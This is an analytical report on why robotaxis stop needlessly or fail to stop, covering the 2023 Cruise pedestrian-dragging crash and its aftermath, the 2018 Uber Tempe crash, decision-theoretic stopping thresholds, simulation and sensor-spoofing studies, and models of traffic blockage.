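The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which the software treated as a vehicle fault. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet or a full block while looking for a place to pull over. A response meant for mechanical trouble therefore limited the pedestrian's injuries, although the software never registered that anyone was there. After detecting the fault, the car took another three seconds to stop. Exponent calls this an "immediate stop", but Koopman notes that Cruise's own definition of this fault level calls for a gradual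 stop.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, so Koopman classes it as a functional insufficiency. That term fits the car's false detection of a side impact better than it fits the map error, because a mislabelled lane is a mistake in the data.

The comparison with a human driver also changes after the impact. Exponent concludes that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without finding out what it was.

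Remote staff did not decide to move the car either. In notes for a meeting with NHTSA the next morning, a Cruise engineer planned to explain that remote assistance had classed the crash as a "minor collision", for which the car was designed to pull over. The timing counts against this, because the staff in Arizona connected only when the car was already moving again. Two weeks later, Cruise told the DMV that the car had moved on its own.

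According to Cruise's interview notes, one remote operator saw the woman "flung onto hood" and heard the bumps, and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either of them. Fortune (2024) reported that the inquiry never established exactly what the remote team saw that evening.

### How far one inquiry reaches

In counts like those the city, Cruise and NHTSA kept, this event might appear as one collision, or as one car that reached a minimal risk condition. Exponent could separate the software's decisions, made fractions of a second apart, and work out which errors mattered. It found that the wrong position, not the lost "pedestrian" label, caused the car to move, and it estimated when braking would have prevented the impact. Neither result could have come from a count. NHTSA had data on thousands of hard braking events but published nothing comparable about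 any single one.

However, the findings don't apply to Cruise's ordinary stops. The rule that moved the car took effect only after the software had detected a collision, and most of the cars that blocked junctions and tram tracks had not hit anything. Those cars must have stopped because of other parts of the system, which Exponent had no reason to examine. Cruise also commissioned the inquiry because the outcome was so severe, so this case isn't evidence of how often its cars misread a scene.

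Even for this one crash, Exponent's review has gaps. It relied on data that Cruise supplied, and Exponent did not have time to evaluate every part of the software involved. The review also left out Cruise's wider safety systems and culture.

### Did complaints about blocked lanes shape the rule?

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise car in San Francisco injured a pedestrian by dragging her as it pulled over after a collision. The city had complained for more than a year about Cruise cars that stopped in traffic lanes and stayed there. Pulling over is the obvious remedy for that, and the city would have wanted it after a minor scrape.

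No published source shows that Cruise programmed its cars to clear the lane because of the complaints. Exponent reviewed Cruise's documents on the purpose of the manoeuvre and the criteria for where a car could pull over. The public version blacks out the justification and leaves only the aim of getting the car "away from active traffic". In a blog post three weeks after the crash, Cruise wrote that the car had tried to pull over "to avoid causing further road safety issues", and did not mention congestion or the city.

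Koopman says only that the rule was "possibly" a response to public criticism, which is plausible but unproven. Pulling over is a common way to reach a minimal risk condition, and in 2022 a Cruise spokesperson was already describing it as the cars' response to technical problems. A simpler possibility is that Cruise extended that response to minor collisions without any pressure from the city.

Koopman thinks the rule was poor, whatever its origin. He argues that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every pedestrian and cyclist, including anyone underneath it. He would accept a brief wait for remote staff, regardless of public pressure to keep traffic moving. Waiting would have caused little delay that night, because remote staff had connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact.

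On other nights, staying still could do more harm. If the network is down, nobody answers and the car stays in the lane. Cruise had also blamed the North Beach jam on a pedestrian who touched one of its cars, and a rule that keeps a car still after any suspected contact would make such interference more effective. The software could not safely exempt light contacts unless it could tell a hand on the door from a person under the bumper, and on 2 October it got the position of the impact wrong. Until it can make that distinction reliably, some needless blocking is probably worth accepting, since delaying a bus is much less harmful than dragging a person under a car.

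### The suspension and the recall

By the morning of 3 October, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but Cruise's staff did not raise it in that day's briefings to officials. They planned to let a 45-second video "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection apparently interrupted the video in three of the meetings. City police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption and asked about the second movement. Cruise showed journalists a clip that ended before the dragging, and kept telling them that the car had stopped immediately, even after senior staff knew this was wrong. Its first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. When the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, it cited both the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no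 proof that Cruise intended to mislead, but it did not interview the regulators. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

Cruise could have acted on the fault much sooner. The day after the crash, its engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix for detecting pedestrians underneath a car or beyond the area right next to it. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided the data did not justify a grounding, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars stayed on the road for another three weeks.

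On 2 November Cruise filed a recall, numbered 23E-086, covering 950 driving systems. It said the defect was that a car could pull over after some collisions when it should stay put, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path. Cruise said that a car with the new software would have stayed still on 2 October. According to the recall record, *Cruise Llc*, the company sent the update to its supervised test cars over the air and promised to fix the driverless cars before they returned to service.

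The recall covered only the collision detection subsystem, not the software that had made the car accelerate towards a woman in a crossing and then failed to predict that the Nissan would hit her.

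## The theory of when to stop for an uncertain hazard

After the collision of October 2023, Cruise's car drove on when it should have stayed still. The cars that blocked junctions for no real hazard made the opposite mistake. A car has to either stop or drive on while it is still uncertain what is ahead, so it risks one of these errors. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, offers a simple rule for weighing the two risks.

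### The basic rule

A robotaxi detects something ahead that may or may not be dangerous, and it can either stop or drive on. The choice depends on three quantities:

- p is the probability that the hazard is real, given what the car has sensed.
- C_stop is the cost of a needless stop, such as delay to the traffic behind or a crash from the rear.
- C_hit is the cost of missing a real hazard by driving on.

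Stopping for a real hazard and driving past a harmless object both count as zero, because both are the right thing to do.

If the car stops, it makes a mistake only when the hazard isn't real. That has a probability of 1 − p, so the expected cost of stopping (the average over many such encounters) is (1 − p) × C_stop. The expected cost of driving on is p × C_hit. Stopping is the cheaper choice when p × C_hit is greater than (1 − p) × C_stop, which rearranges to:

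p > C_stop / (C_stop + C_hit)

If, to use invented figures, a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and a missed hazard does 1,000, the car should stop whenever the probability of a hazard is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. It should therefore stop even when it is 99.8 per cent sure that the road is clear.

On a tram track, a needless stop might do 50 units of harm. The threshold for stopping then rises to 50/1,050, or about 4.8 per cent. A car that estimates a 1 per cent chance of a real hazard should stop on the ordinary street but keep going on the track, even though its sensors detect the same thing in both places.

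The formula leaves some things out. A stop on the track delays the tram whether or not the hazard is real, but counting that delay in both cases barely changes the threshold, which becomes 50/1,000, or 5 per cent. A more important omission is that braking may come too late to prevent all of the harm. If it would prevent only half, the threshold on the track rises to 50/550, or about 9 per cent. A car can also slow down without stopping, which is less disruptive and makes any collision less severe.

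### Why most stops can be needless

Most things that might be hazards turn out to be harmless. Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 ambiguous objects, such as drifting bags, shadows and people standing near the kerb, and 10 of them are real hazards. Its detector catches 99 per cent of real hazards (its sensitivity) and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of harmless objects. On average, it will flag 9.9 of the 10 hazards and 99.9 of the 9,990 harmless objects. If the cars stop for every flagged object, they will stop about 110 times, and about 91 per cent of those stops will be needless.

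Although most of these alarms are false, each one still means a 9 per cent chance of a real hazard. That is above both of the earlier thresholds, so the cars should stop every time, even on tram tracks. If a city found that nine in ten of a fleet's stops were needless, it could not conclude from this alone that the cars were too cautious.

If only 1 of the 10,000 objects were a real hazard, an alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being correct. The car should still stop on an ordinary street, but not on the track. Software tuned for streets where people often step out will therefore stop too readily in quieter places, unless it takes the location into account.

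Engineers can also tune a detector to raise fewer false alarms, but it will then miss more real hazards. The table compares the detector above with a hypothetical one that catches 90 per cent of hazards and raises false alarms for 0.1 per cent of harmless objects. The comparison uses the original 10,000 objects, with 10 real hazards.

| Detector setting | Needless stops | Missed hazards | Total cost if a needless stop costs 1 | Total cost if it costs 50 |
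|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99.9 | 0.1 | About 200 | About 5,100 |
| Relaxed | 10 | 1 | About 1,010 | About 1,500 |

On ordinary streets, the sensitive setting causes about a fifth as much total harm as the relaxed one. On tram tracks, the relaxed setting causes less than a third as much as the sensitive one, even though it misses ten times as many hazards. A fleet that uses one setting everywhere will therefore use the wrong one on some streets. To reduce harm on both kinds of street, engineers need a detector that raises fewer false alarms without missing more hazards.

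This analysis assumes that the car's estimate of p is roughly right. Koopman and Widen point out that machine-learned software has difficulty recognising things missing from its training data. If few people in that data wore yellow, the software may not recognise someone in yellow directing traffic as a construction worker, or even as a person. It may also mistake emergency tape for harmless plastic. Then p would be close to zero when it should be high, and lowering the threshold would help little.

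### What a longer stop costs

C_stop is far higher for a car that blocks a lane for 20 minutes than for one that pauses for three seconds. It can also rise faster than the length of the stop. Fire chief Jeanine Nicholson told the California Public Utilities Commission that a fire can double in size in one minute. At that rate, a fire engine held up for three minutes would arrive at a fire eight times as large.

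The effect of a stop also depends on the street. SFMTA noted that a small residential street may carry only dozens of travellers an hour, while others carry thousands or tens of thousands. Drivers may also swerve dangerously around a stopped car, and 911 callers had described some driving onto the pavement.

Most of these costs fall on people outside the car. If the operator bears only 1 of the total cost of 50 on the tram track, its threshold for stopping is 0.1 per cent, while the best threshold for everyone is 4.8 per cent. Whenever p lies between the two, the operator gains from a stop that leaves the public worse off. The operator bears more of the cost of a collision, because it may face a lawsuit, a recall or the loss of its permit. Cruise also had to report collisions but not blocked lanes, which probably widened the gap between the two thresholds.

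A short stop can still be worth making for the information it provides. Suppose the car is on the track and p is 2 per cent. Driving on has an expected loss of 20, compared with 49 for a full stop. A pause of a few seconds might involve a loss of only 2 and show whether the hazard is real, which would make it by far the best choice. Even if the pause had only a 10 per cent chance of showing this, it would be as good as driving on.

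If the car learns nothing by pausing, it faces the same choice as before and has lost 2 by waiting. A car stopped in front of a row of traffic cones is in roughly this position, because the cones will look the same in ten minutes. It needs information from somewhere else, such as a remote adviser, and that is worth waiting for only if it comes quickly.

The rule also treats each car separately, but cars in a fleet can fail together. Suppose each of 100 cars independently has a 1 per cent chance of getting stuck in a given hour. On average, one gets stuck. The average is the same if all 100 depend on one server that has a 1 per cent chance of failing and stopping them all. But a city can cope with one stuck car much more easily than with a hundred. If the harm grows with the square of the number stuck, the shared server causes about 50 times as much harm on average.

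In June 2022, a server failure disabled nearly 60 Cruise cars. A flaw in perception software could also disable many cars, because every car with the same release shares the flaw. Koopman and Widen therefore include correlated losses in their definition of risk, where a pattern of losses can matter more than the individual losses would suggest. They also suggest that a robotaxi should avoid a road where another robotaxi is already stuck.

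### When every path looks unsafe

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) used the term "freezing robot problem" for cases where caution stops a robot completely. Once the robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe.

One cause is the way uncertainty builds up in a forecast. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, starts from a common method that assumes each person will keep walking at a steady speed. In simplified form, the uncertainty grows like this:

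Σ(t+1) = A Σ(t) Aᵀ + W

Σ(t) describes the uncertainty in the forecast of a person's position and speed t steps ahead. A is the motion model, a matrix that carries the forecast forward by one step, and Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. W is the uncertainty added at each step because people speed up, slow down and turn. The planner has no measurements of the future to correct the forecast, so the uncertainty keeps growing.

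If the forecast of a pedestrian's speed could be wrong by 1 metre per second either way, the pedestrian's possible positions span 2 metres after one second and 8 metres, more than the width of two traffic lanes, after four. The possible positions of a few pedestrians are then enough to cover the whole street.

Trautman argues that better prediction isn't enough to keep a robot from freezing. Even with exact predictions of everyone's path, a robot would freeze or make a long detour if people were walking towards it shoulder to shoulder. People get through such crowds because they make room for one another, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed doesn't account for this. In one trial, a robot moved so far out of people's way that it hit a wall.

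Trautman's alternative was cooperative planning, which forecasts the robot's path and the people's paths together, so that each adjusts to the others. Trautman compared several planners over 488 runs in a busy cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the best cooperative planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

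This is good evidence for a slow indoor robot, but a car that wrongly expects a pedestrian to make room can do far more damage, so its designers have more reason to assume the worst. In worst-case planning, the robot allows for every movement others could make within set limits. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) explains that this approach is appealing because the planner doesn't need accurate forecasts of behaviour as long as those limits hold. But the dissertation also notes that it is known to make robots freeze in dense crowds.

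Other researchers are trying to make self-driving cars cooperate with other road users. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) describes a method that forecasts how others would react to the car's own plan. The car needs this forecast to choose a plan, but the forecast depends on the plan. The method therefore generates many candidate plans, forecasts the reaction to each, and compares the results for safety and efficiency.

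A frozen planner gets two terms of the basic rule wrong. It overestimates p because it ignores the chance that others will give way. If it also forbids any path with some risk of collision, it in effect sets C_stop to zero. That makes the threshold zero, so any p above zero stops the car. Nobody has published evidence that Cruise's planner worked like this.

Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, argue that if a car always gives way, pedestrians will learn to step out in front of it every time, until it makes no progress. The basic rule doesn't account for this because it assumes that stopping doesn't affect the number of hazards, but each stop could encourage more people to step out.

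Soni and Fox propose that the car should sometimes not yield. In their model, a pedestrian and a car approach the same point, and on each turn both choose to move one square or two. Yielding takes time, and a collision counts as a much larger loss for both, also measured in seconds. The best strategy for each is to become more likely to yield as they get closer, but always to keep a small chance of not yielding.

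They tested this with 27 volunteers, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take tiny steps, and a person on board could cut the power. The model fitted the volunteers' behaviour closely, but only if they considered a collision as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox found this penalty surprisingly low. They suggest that people were partly avoiding an uncomfortably close pass, not just a collision.

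The person on board had to make three emergency stops. The volunteers involved said they had deliberately tested this person and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard. Three cases are very few, but they fit the argument that people push harder when they know a vehicle will stop. The experiment didn't compare the car with one that always yields, so it doesn't show that occasionally not yielding prevents freezing.

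### Uber's one-second delay

Designers who worry about needless stops can build a car that fails to stop when it should. On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator on board was supposed to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, found that the system had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It never identified her as a pedestrian, and kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time it switched, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it did not recognize that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a marked crosswalk.

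According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 43 mph. It then held back from braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay, which it called "action suppression", and said it was there to prevent false alarms from causing extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator time to take over. But the system didn't alert the operator when the delay began, and she had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone.

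When the second was up, the system still did not brake hard, because Uber allowed full braking only if it could prevent the crash altogether, and by then full braking could not. The system instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber's one-second delay was a way to get more information, like the pause on the tram track. A stationary car loses only time by waiting, but Uber's car travelled about 18 metres during that second and used up most of the distance it had left for braking.

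The delay probably wasn't the main reason the woman died. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once, within Uber's limit on how suddenly the car could brake, would have reduced the impact speed only to the low 30s mph. Under the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, braking at once would have reduced it to the low 20s, which might well have saved her life. The system lost much more time in the four seconds before the emergency, when it failed to predict her path.

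The ban on hard braking when a crash was unavoidable is hard to defend under the basic rule, since braking that prevents half of the harm is still worth half as much as braking that prevents all of it. The NTSB concluded that the ban had increased the risk of testing on public roads. It was less critical of the delay, which it said "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" because false alarms can be expected in a system still under development. But it thought that the ban and the delay together had removed layers of protection. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking to avoid radar interference.

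The delay made sense only if the operator was paying attention. With the invented figures used earlier, an operator who catches 99 out of every 100 missed hazards reduces C_hit from 1,000 to 10, which raises the threshold for braking to about 9 per cent. If the operator is looking at a phone, the threshold should return to 0.1 per cent. Uber's system behaved the same way whether or not the operator was watching.

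Uber had reason to worry about braking too often. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had rear-ended its test cars 25 times, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these crashes followed needless braking. After Tempe, Uber removed the delay and told investigators that false alarms were not causing more hard braking. By then it was testing at no more than 25 mph and had changed much else in the software, so this doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph. It does suggest that a company can make its cars less likely to brake too late without making them brake needlessly more often.

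### Is stopping a safe default?

At the state hearing in August 2023, both companies defended their cars' stops as the safest option. Waymo's David Margines said that its cars were designed to stop "wherever is the safest course of action", and Cruise's Prashanthi Raman said that the DMV required such behaviour. There is a good case for stopping when a car can no longer judge its surroundings, because a stationary car can't run anyone over and can stay still even if its sensors or software have failed. But a company that treats stopping as the safest choice everywhere is assuming that C_stop is low everywhere.

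City agencies rejected that assumption. SFMTA argued that a stop in a traffic lane doesn't count as planned just because the designers made stopping the car's default. In a letter read at the hearing, the Los Angeles Fire Department relayed reports from San Francisco that robotaxis had stopped in one-way streets, forcing emergency vehicles to back up, and that one had parked on a fire hose.

Koopman and Widen want such harm to others counted as a loss, and they trace the problem partly to industry standards. ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of vehicle systems, defines harm as injury to people and covers malfunctions, so it might not apply to a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance while working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers functional insufficiencies, where a system falls short without malfunctioning, but it is based on the assumption that most losses will come from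 crashes.

They also object to relying on a cost calculation at all, because a single total can hide who gets hurt. In their hypothetical example, total road deaths fall by half but pedestrian deaths double, which many people would find unacceptable. They would add fixed constraints, such as requiring a robotaxi to leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its lights or siren on is nearby, whatever collision risk the software estimates.

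Regulators can check whether a car followed a rule, such as leaving the lane for a fire engine, much more easily than whether it correctly estimated the probability of a hazard. But rules can conflict. If the only way out of the fire engine's path is past someone who may step into the road, the designers still have to decide which risk is worse.

The basic rule shows that no single threshold suits every street, and that stopping may have been the right decision even if it turns out to have been needless. Whether Cruise's thresholds were sensible depends on real probabilities and consequences, which the rule doesn't provide.

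People who agree on the chance of a collision can still disagree widely about whether a car should stop, depending on how they weigh a collision against delay. The Cruise car at Carl and Cole Streets held up a tram with 140 riders for about 7 minutes, a total delay of 58,800 seconds. Soni and Fox expect that people would value avoiding a real collision at something like millions of seconds. At five million, stopping on those tracks would be justified if the chance of a collision were above a threshold of about 1.2 per cent. If a collision would kill someone with 40 years left to live, the loss would be about 1.3 billion seconds, and the threshold would fall to about 0.005 per cent, or 1 in 21,000.

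On the second figure, delay to passengers would almost never justify driving on towards someone who might be killed. The case against long stops would have to be that the stop itself endangers lives by blocking an ambulance, that the car is learning nothing by waiting, or that it could creep out of the way at a speed unlikely to hurt anyone. Bystanders can time a stop and count the people stuck behind it, but they would need the company's logs to find out what probability the car's software assigned to a hazard and whether waiting changed that estimate.

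## Experiments and simulations of needless stops

In a simulator or on a closed track, researchers can run the same scene many times, remove one object and see whether the car still stops, which they couldn't do with the Cruise cars on Mission Street. Most of this research uses Autoware or Apollo, a system made by the Chinese company Baidu. Both have published code, so when one of them stops for no good reason, researchers can often find the rule that caused it.

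### Stopping on an empty road

In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that make a self-driving car stop when its path is clear. They gave the planning software the exact size and position of every object, so any needless stop came from the planner, not the sensors.

The search program started from 40 simulated drives through eight kinds of situation, such as following a lane or crossing a junction. It added objects that should make no difference, such as boxes beside the road, and checked whether the planner gave up its manoeuvre. If the car kept going, the program measured how close the code had come to a decision to stop. It then kept the most promising arrangements, moved the objects slightly and tried again.

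The search found nine flaws across two versions of Apollo and one version of Autoware. Seven could leave the car stopped permanently, one could keep it from ever making a necessary lane change, and one caused an emergency stop. Wan and colleagues traced eight to over-cautious settings or rules, and the other to a probable programming error.

One of these flaws was Apollo's fixed margin of 0.4 metres from any stationary object. If a box stands just outside each edge of a 2.7-metre lane, the margins leave 1.9 metres for a car that is 2.11 metres wide, so the planner treats the lane as blocked even though nothing is in it. Autoware, whose margin was 1.2 metres, stopped about 10 metres short of two boxes in simulation and was still there half an hour later.

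Apollo had another flaw at four-way stops, where it waits for any vehicle or bicycle that arrived first. It counted every bicycle within 5 metres of the centre of a lane, including those parked off the road, so two parked bicycles could keep the car waiting at an empty junction forever.

A fixed margin doesn't account for the car's speed or what is lost by waiting, though both should matter under the theory of stopping. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows down. They also warn that the existing margins may be that wide for safety, so simply cutting them could cause collisions.

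Later tests found similar behaviour in other systems. *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), which covers four open systems, reports that some cars would not overtake a stationary vehicle even though the next lane was clear. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a car that successfully merged onto a road ahead of a vehicle 35 metres from the merge point. When a second vehicle was added 10 metres behind the first, the car waited for both to pass. The second vehicle should have made no difference, because a car that can merge ahead of the first is also ahead of the second.

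Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested a newer version of Autoware in a simulated town, again giving it correct information about other road users. Over about 3,500 laps, they found two ways in which it got stuck or stopped needlessly:

- At a roundabout, another car edged in and Autoware changed its path to keep clear. An error in the replanning then left it stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in particular positions, and Autoware's developers fixed it once they knew.
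- At a junction, Autoware had a green light to turn left but stopped for a car on the cross street, blocking the traffic behind. Its forecasts took no account of traffic lights, so it expected the other car to drive through a red.

Cruise's left-turn crash in June 2022 also began with a wrong prediction, but in that case the software had expected the other driver to obey the rules.

Autoware was too cautious in some situations and not cautious enough in others. It overreacted to a car cutting in ahead in 81 per cent of cases, but when a pedestrian crossed away from a marked crossing, it hit them in 79 per cent of cases. Cruise's cars showed a milder version of both problems on the street.

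A flaw in a car's program logic can also make it stop permanently, which a bystander would see as timidity. At a stop sign, Apollo places an imaginary wall in front of the car and removes it when it is time to go. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes a simulated run in which a failed lane change made Apollo recalculate its route and erase its planning history. Because the front of the car was already over the stop line, the software no longer classed the scene as a stop sign and never removed the wall.

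### From open code to a commercial fleet

It is uncertain how far these flaws carry over to Cruise's or Waymo's software, because Wan and colleagues could test only open-source code. The fixed margins they found were in planners built from written rules. A planner that learns from data may have no such margins, though its flaws may be harder to trace.

Commercial cars can also contact remote staff, who should be able to turn a permanent stop into a short one. Autoware waited indefinitely in front of the boxes, but a Cruise adviser might have confirmed within a minute that the lane was clear. Remote help doesn't always work, though. Wan and colleagues cite a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than 10 minutes at traffic cones that were not blocking the road. The display inside showed the surroundings correctly, so they suspected the planner was at fault. The car called remote staff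 twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew eventually had to come.

The experiments make it more plausible that some of the Cruise cars that had to be retrieved also stopped because their planner was working but found no path, though confirming this would require Cruise's logs.

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) tried to sort real incidents by the part of the system that failed. Five of the eleven entries in their table involve perception, alone or with another part. They worked from news reports and public records, without logs, so their categories are better read as informed guesses than as measured shares. For example, they attribute the North Beach jam to control, although neither of Cruise's two explanations was a control failure.

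Outsiders can test a commercial car without seeing its code. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla running its Full Self-Driving software on a closed track, against a dummy car and a dummy child on robotic platforms. The car avoided a collision in all ten cases. These tests end as soon as a collision is no longer possible, so a car that stopped in time and then blocked the road for ten minutes would pass.

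### Projected people and mirrored cars

Other experiments show the car's sensors something that isn't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) used flat images to fool two commercial driver-assistance systems, including Tesla's. A pedestrian projected onto a closed road made a Tesla slow from 18 to 14 mph. A stop sign shown for half a second in a video advertisement made the car stop in the middle of the road.

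The Tesla had no lidar, which should not register a flat image as a solid object. Most robotaxis do have it, so more recent work has attacked lidar itself. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) used mirrors to create false obstacles for a real car running Autoware, with a safety driver on board. With the mirrors at 30 degrees, the false obstacle appeared only when the car was within a few metres, and the car braked hard. At 45 degrees, it appeared earlier, and the car slowed briefly before stopping.

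*MirrorGuard* (2026) tests the same idea in simulation. A tilted reflective board produced lidar readings that Autoware labelled as a car, and Autoware stopped. In the control, which kept the board but switched off its reflection, Autoware detected no car and did not stop, so the reflection must have been the cause.

The software put the probability that the false car existed at nearly 1. Under the basic rule for stopping, a car with that estimate should stop on any street, however disruptive the delay. Adjusting the threshold would not have helped, because the mistake was in the estimate. *MirrorGuard* instead proposes filtering out the false readings. With the board at 45 degrees, the filter removed about 98.9 per cent of them, leaving too few for Autoware to track as an object.

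Pictures painted in perspective, which look solid from one viewpoint, can also fool a car. In the simulations in *PHANTOM* (2025), they worked every time from 7 to 8 metres away in sunny or cloudy conditions, at speeds between 20 and 50 mph. A car doing 50 mph needs about 30 metres to stop even under hard braking, so it would pass the picture before slowing much and then have no reason to stop. The main danger at the higher speeds is therefore being hit from behind.

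All of these tests involve deliberate deception, and they show that a false detection can stop a car but don't measure how often this happens. The closest reports from real roads are Tesla owners' complaints that their cars braked on sunny roads with shadows across them. No published account attributes a Cruise stop to a mirror or a projected image, and the 2023 cone protests used a cruder trick with a real object.

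### From one blocked lane to a divided city

A stopped car can slow traffic until a queue builds up, or it can combine with other stopped cars to block a street completely.

A queue can outlast the stop that caused it. In a hypothetical example, a robotaxi blocks one lane of a two-lane, one-way street for 20 minutes, and each lane can carry 800 cars an hour. If 1,200 cars an hour arrive, the queue grows to about 133 cars. Once the robotaxi leaves, the street can carry 400 more cars an hour than arrive, so the queue clears in another 20 minutes. If 1,500 cars an hour arrive, the queue reaches about 233 cars and the spare capacity is only 100 cars an hour, so it takes 2 hours and 20 minutes to clear. That is in line with the Market Street tunnel study that San Francisco cited.

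These figures assume that nobody turns off to avoid the queue. More realistic simulations drop that assumption. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) simulates lanes that are each blocked by one stopped vehicle, on a grid of 16 junctions and on a model of the German city of Ingolstadt. Drivers who learn of the blockage can change route, and traffic near it slows down. The paper tests traffic signals that adapt to incidents of any kind and does not study robotaxis.

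Such simulators often "teleport" vehicles that have been stuck too long, moving them out of the jam, which can make severe congestion look milder than it would be. The researchers exempted the blocking vehicles and the queue directly behind them, so at least the incident itself stayed in the simulation.

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019) studied how stopped cars can block roads completely. They considered hackers disabling many cars at once, but their model applies to cars that stop together for any reason. It uses percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered obstacles form a barrier.

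Two stopped cars in neighbouring lanes form a barrier if they are too close together for a third car to weave between them. Vivek and colleagues set that distance, s, at 14 metres between the cars' centres. On a road of length L, the probability that two randomly placed cars are that close is:

q = (s/L) × (2 − s/L)

To close a road with ℓ lanes, one stopped car in each lane must line up with the next, which takes ℓ − 1 close pairs. If each lane contains n stopped cars, there are n^ℓ ways to pick one from each. The probability that at least one of these combinations closes the road is then:

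P = 1 − [1 − q^(ℓ−1)]^(n^ℓ)

The table applies this formula to one kilometre of road.

| Stopped cars per km in each lane | Chance that two lanes are closed | Chance that three lanes are closed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% |

Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, or about 30 per cent of the cars on the road in medium traffic, the street network broke into separate pieces, and access to hospitals and fire stations fell sharply. With fewer than about 2,500 stopped cars, more than 95 per cent of street links stayed open.

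Cruise's worst known outage stopped nearly 60 cars, about a fortieth of that number. By this model, Cruise's 2023 fleet was too small to cut parts of a large city off from each other, but a fleet of many thousands might do so if it depended on a single server.

In the model, stopped cars are spread at random, but Cruise's often stopped in clusters. For a given number of cars, the model therefore probably understates how easily robotaxis block individual streets and overstates how easily they divide a whole city. It also counts every single-lane street as closed once any car in the city has stopped, even if none is on that street. It covers only a single moment and leaves out tow trucks, field crews and remote staff.

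Vivek and colleagues suggest splitting connected cars among separate networks, so that one failure can't affect them all. If each of 20 networks served 5 per cent of the connected cars, the failure of any one would have less than a 10 per cent chance of cutting the city into parts that cars can't travel between. A robotaxi company could similarly divide its cars among separate servers.

The formula closely fits simulated roads and recorded positions of real traffic, but nobody has tested its prediction for a whole city. San Francisco recorded how long some buses and trams waited, but not how traffic spread through the streets around a stopped robotaxi. There also seem to be no models built specifically for robotaxi blockages. Such models would need data on where each car stopped and for how long, which the companies have not published.

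### The driver behind

A sudden stop is most dangerous for whoever is following. In a driving simulator, 35 people followed an automated car along a motorway until it came upon a stranded vehicle. The automated car braked at 4 metres per second squared, almost exactly the threshold that NHTSA used for Cruise's hard braking events. Depending on the run, it stopped in its lane, pulled onto the hard shoulder or swerved left round the obstacle.

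The drivers coped worst when the car stopped in its lane. Of 33 drivers with usable data, 24 came within 1.6 seconds of a collision, compared with 10 of 29 when the car pulled onto the shoulder and 16 of 31 when it swerved left. Nobody ran into the back of the car, but one driver in the next lane, who had no need to react, moved over to give it room and hit a vehicle coming up from behind.

Most of the participants were young men, and the speeds were 80 to 100 km/h. The reaction times are more likely to transfer to San Francisco, but the other results don't. Drivers took about 1.4 seconds to respond, and at 25 mph a car covers nearly 16 metres in that time. Anyone following more closely than that depends on the car in front not braking much harder than they do.

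People may follow automated cars more closely than they follow human drivers. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reviews simulator studies in which drivers left shorter gaps as the share of automated vehicles rose. If drivers did the same on city streets, needless braking would cause more crashes. Waymo's record on the street doesn't support this, since other vehicles hit its cars from behind less often than they hit human-driven ones.

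The same review describes an experiment with sudden braking in which startled drivers braked harder than any of four standard car-following models predicted. *MirrorGuard* used a model of this general type for the car behind, as did Vivek and colleagues for all their traffic, so their simulated drivers may also brake too gently. A real driver who brakes harder than the model predicts might avoid the car in front but be hit by the one behind.

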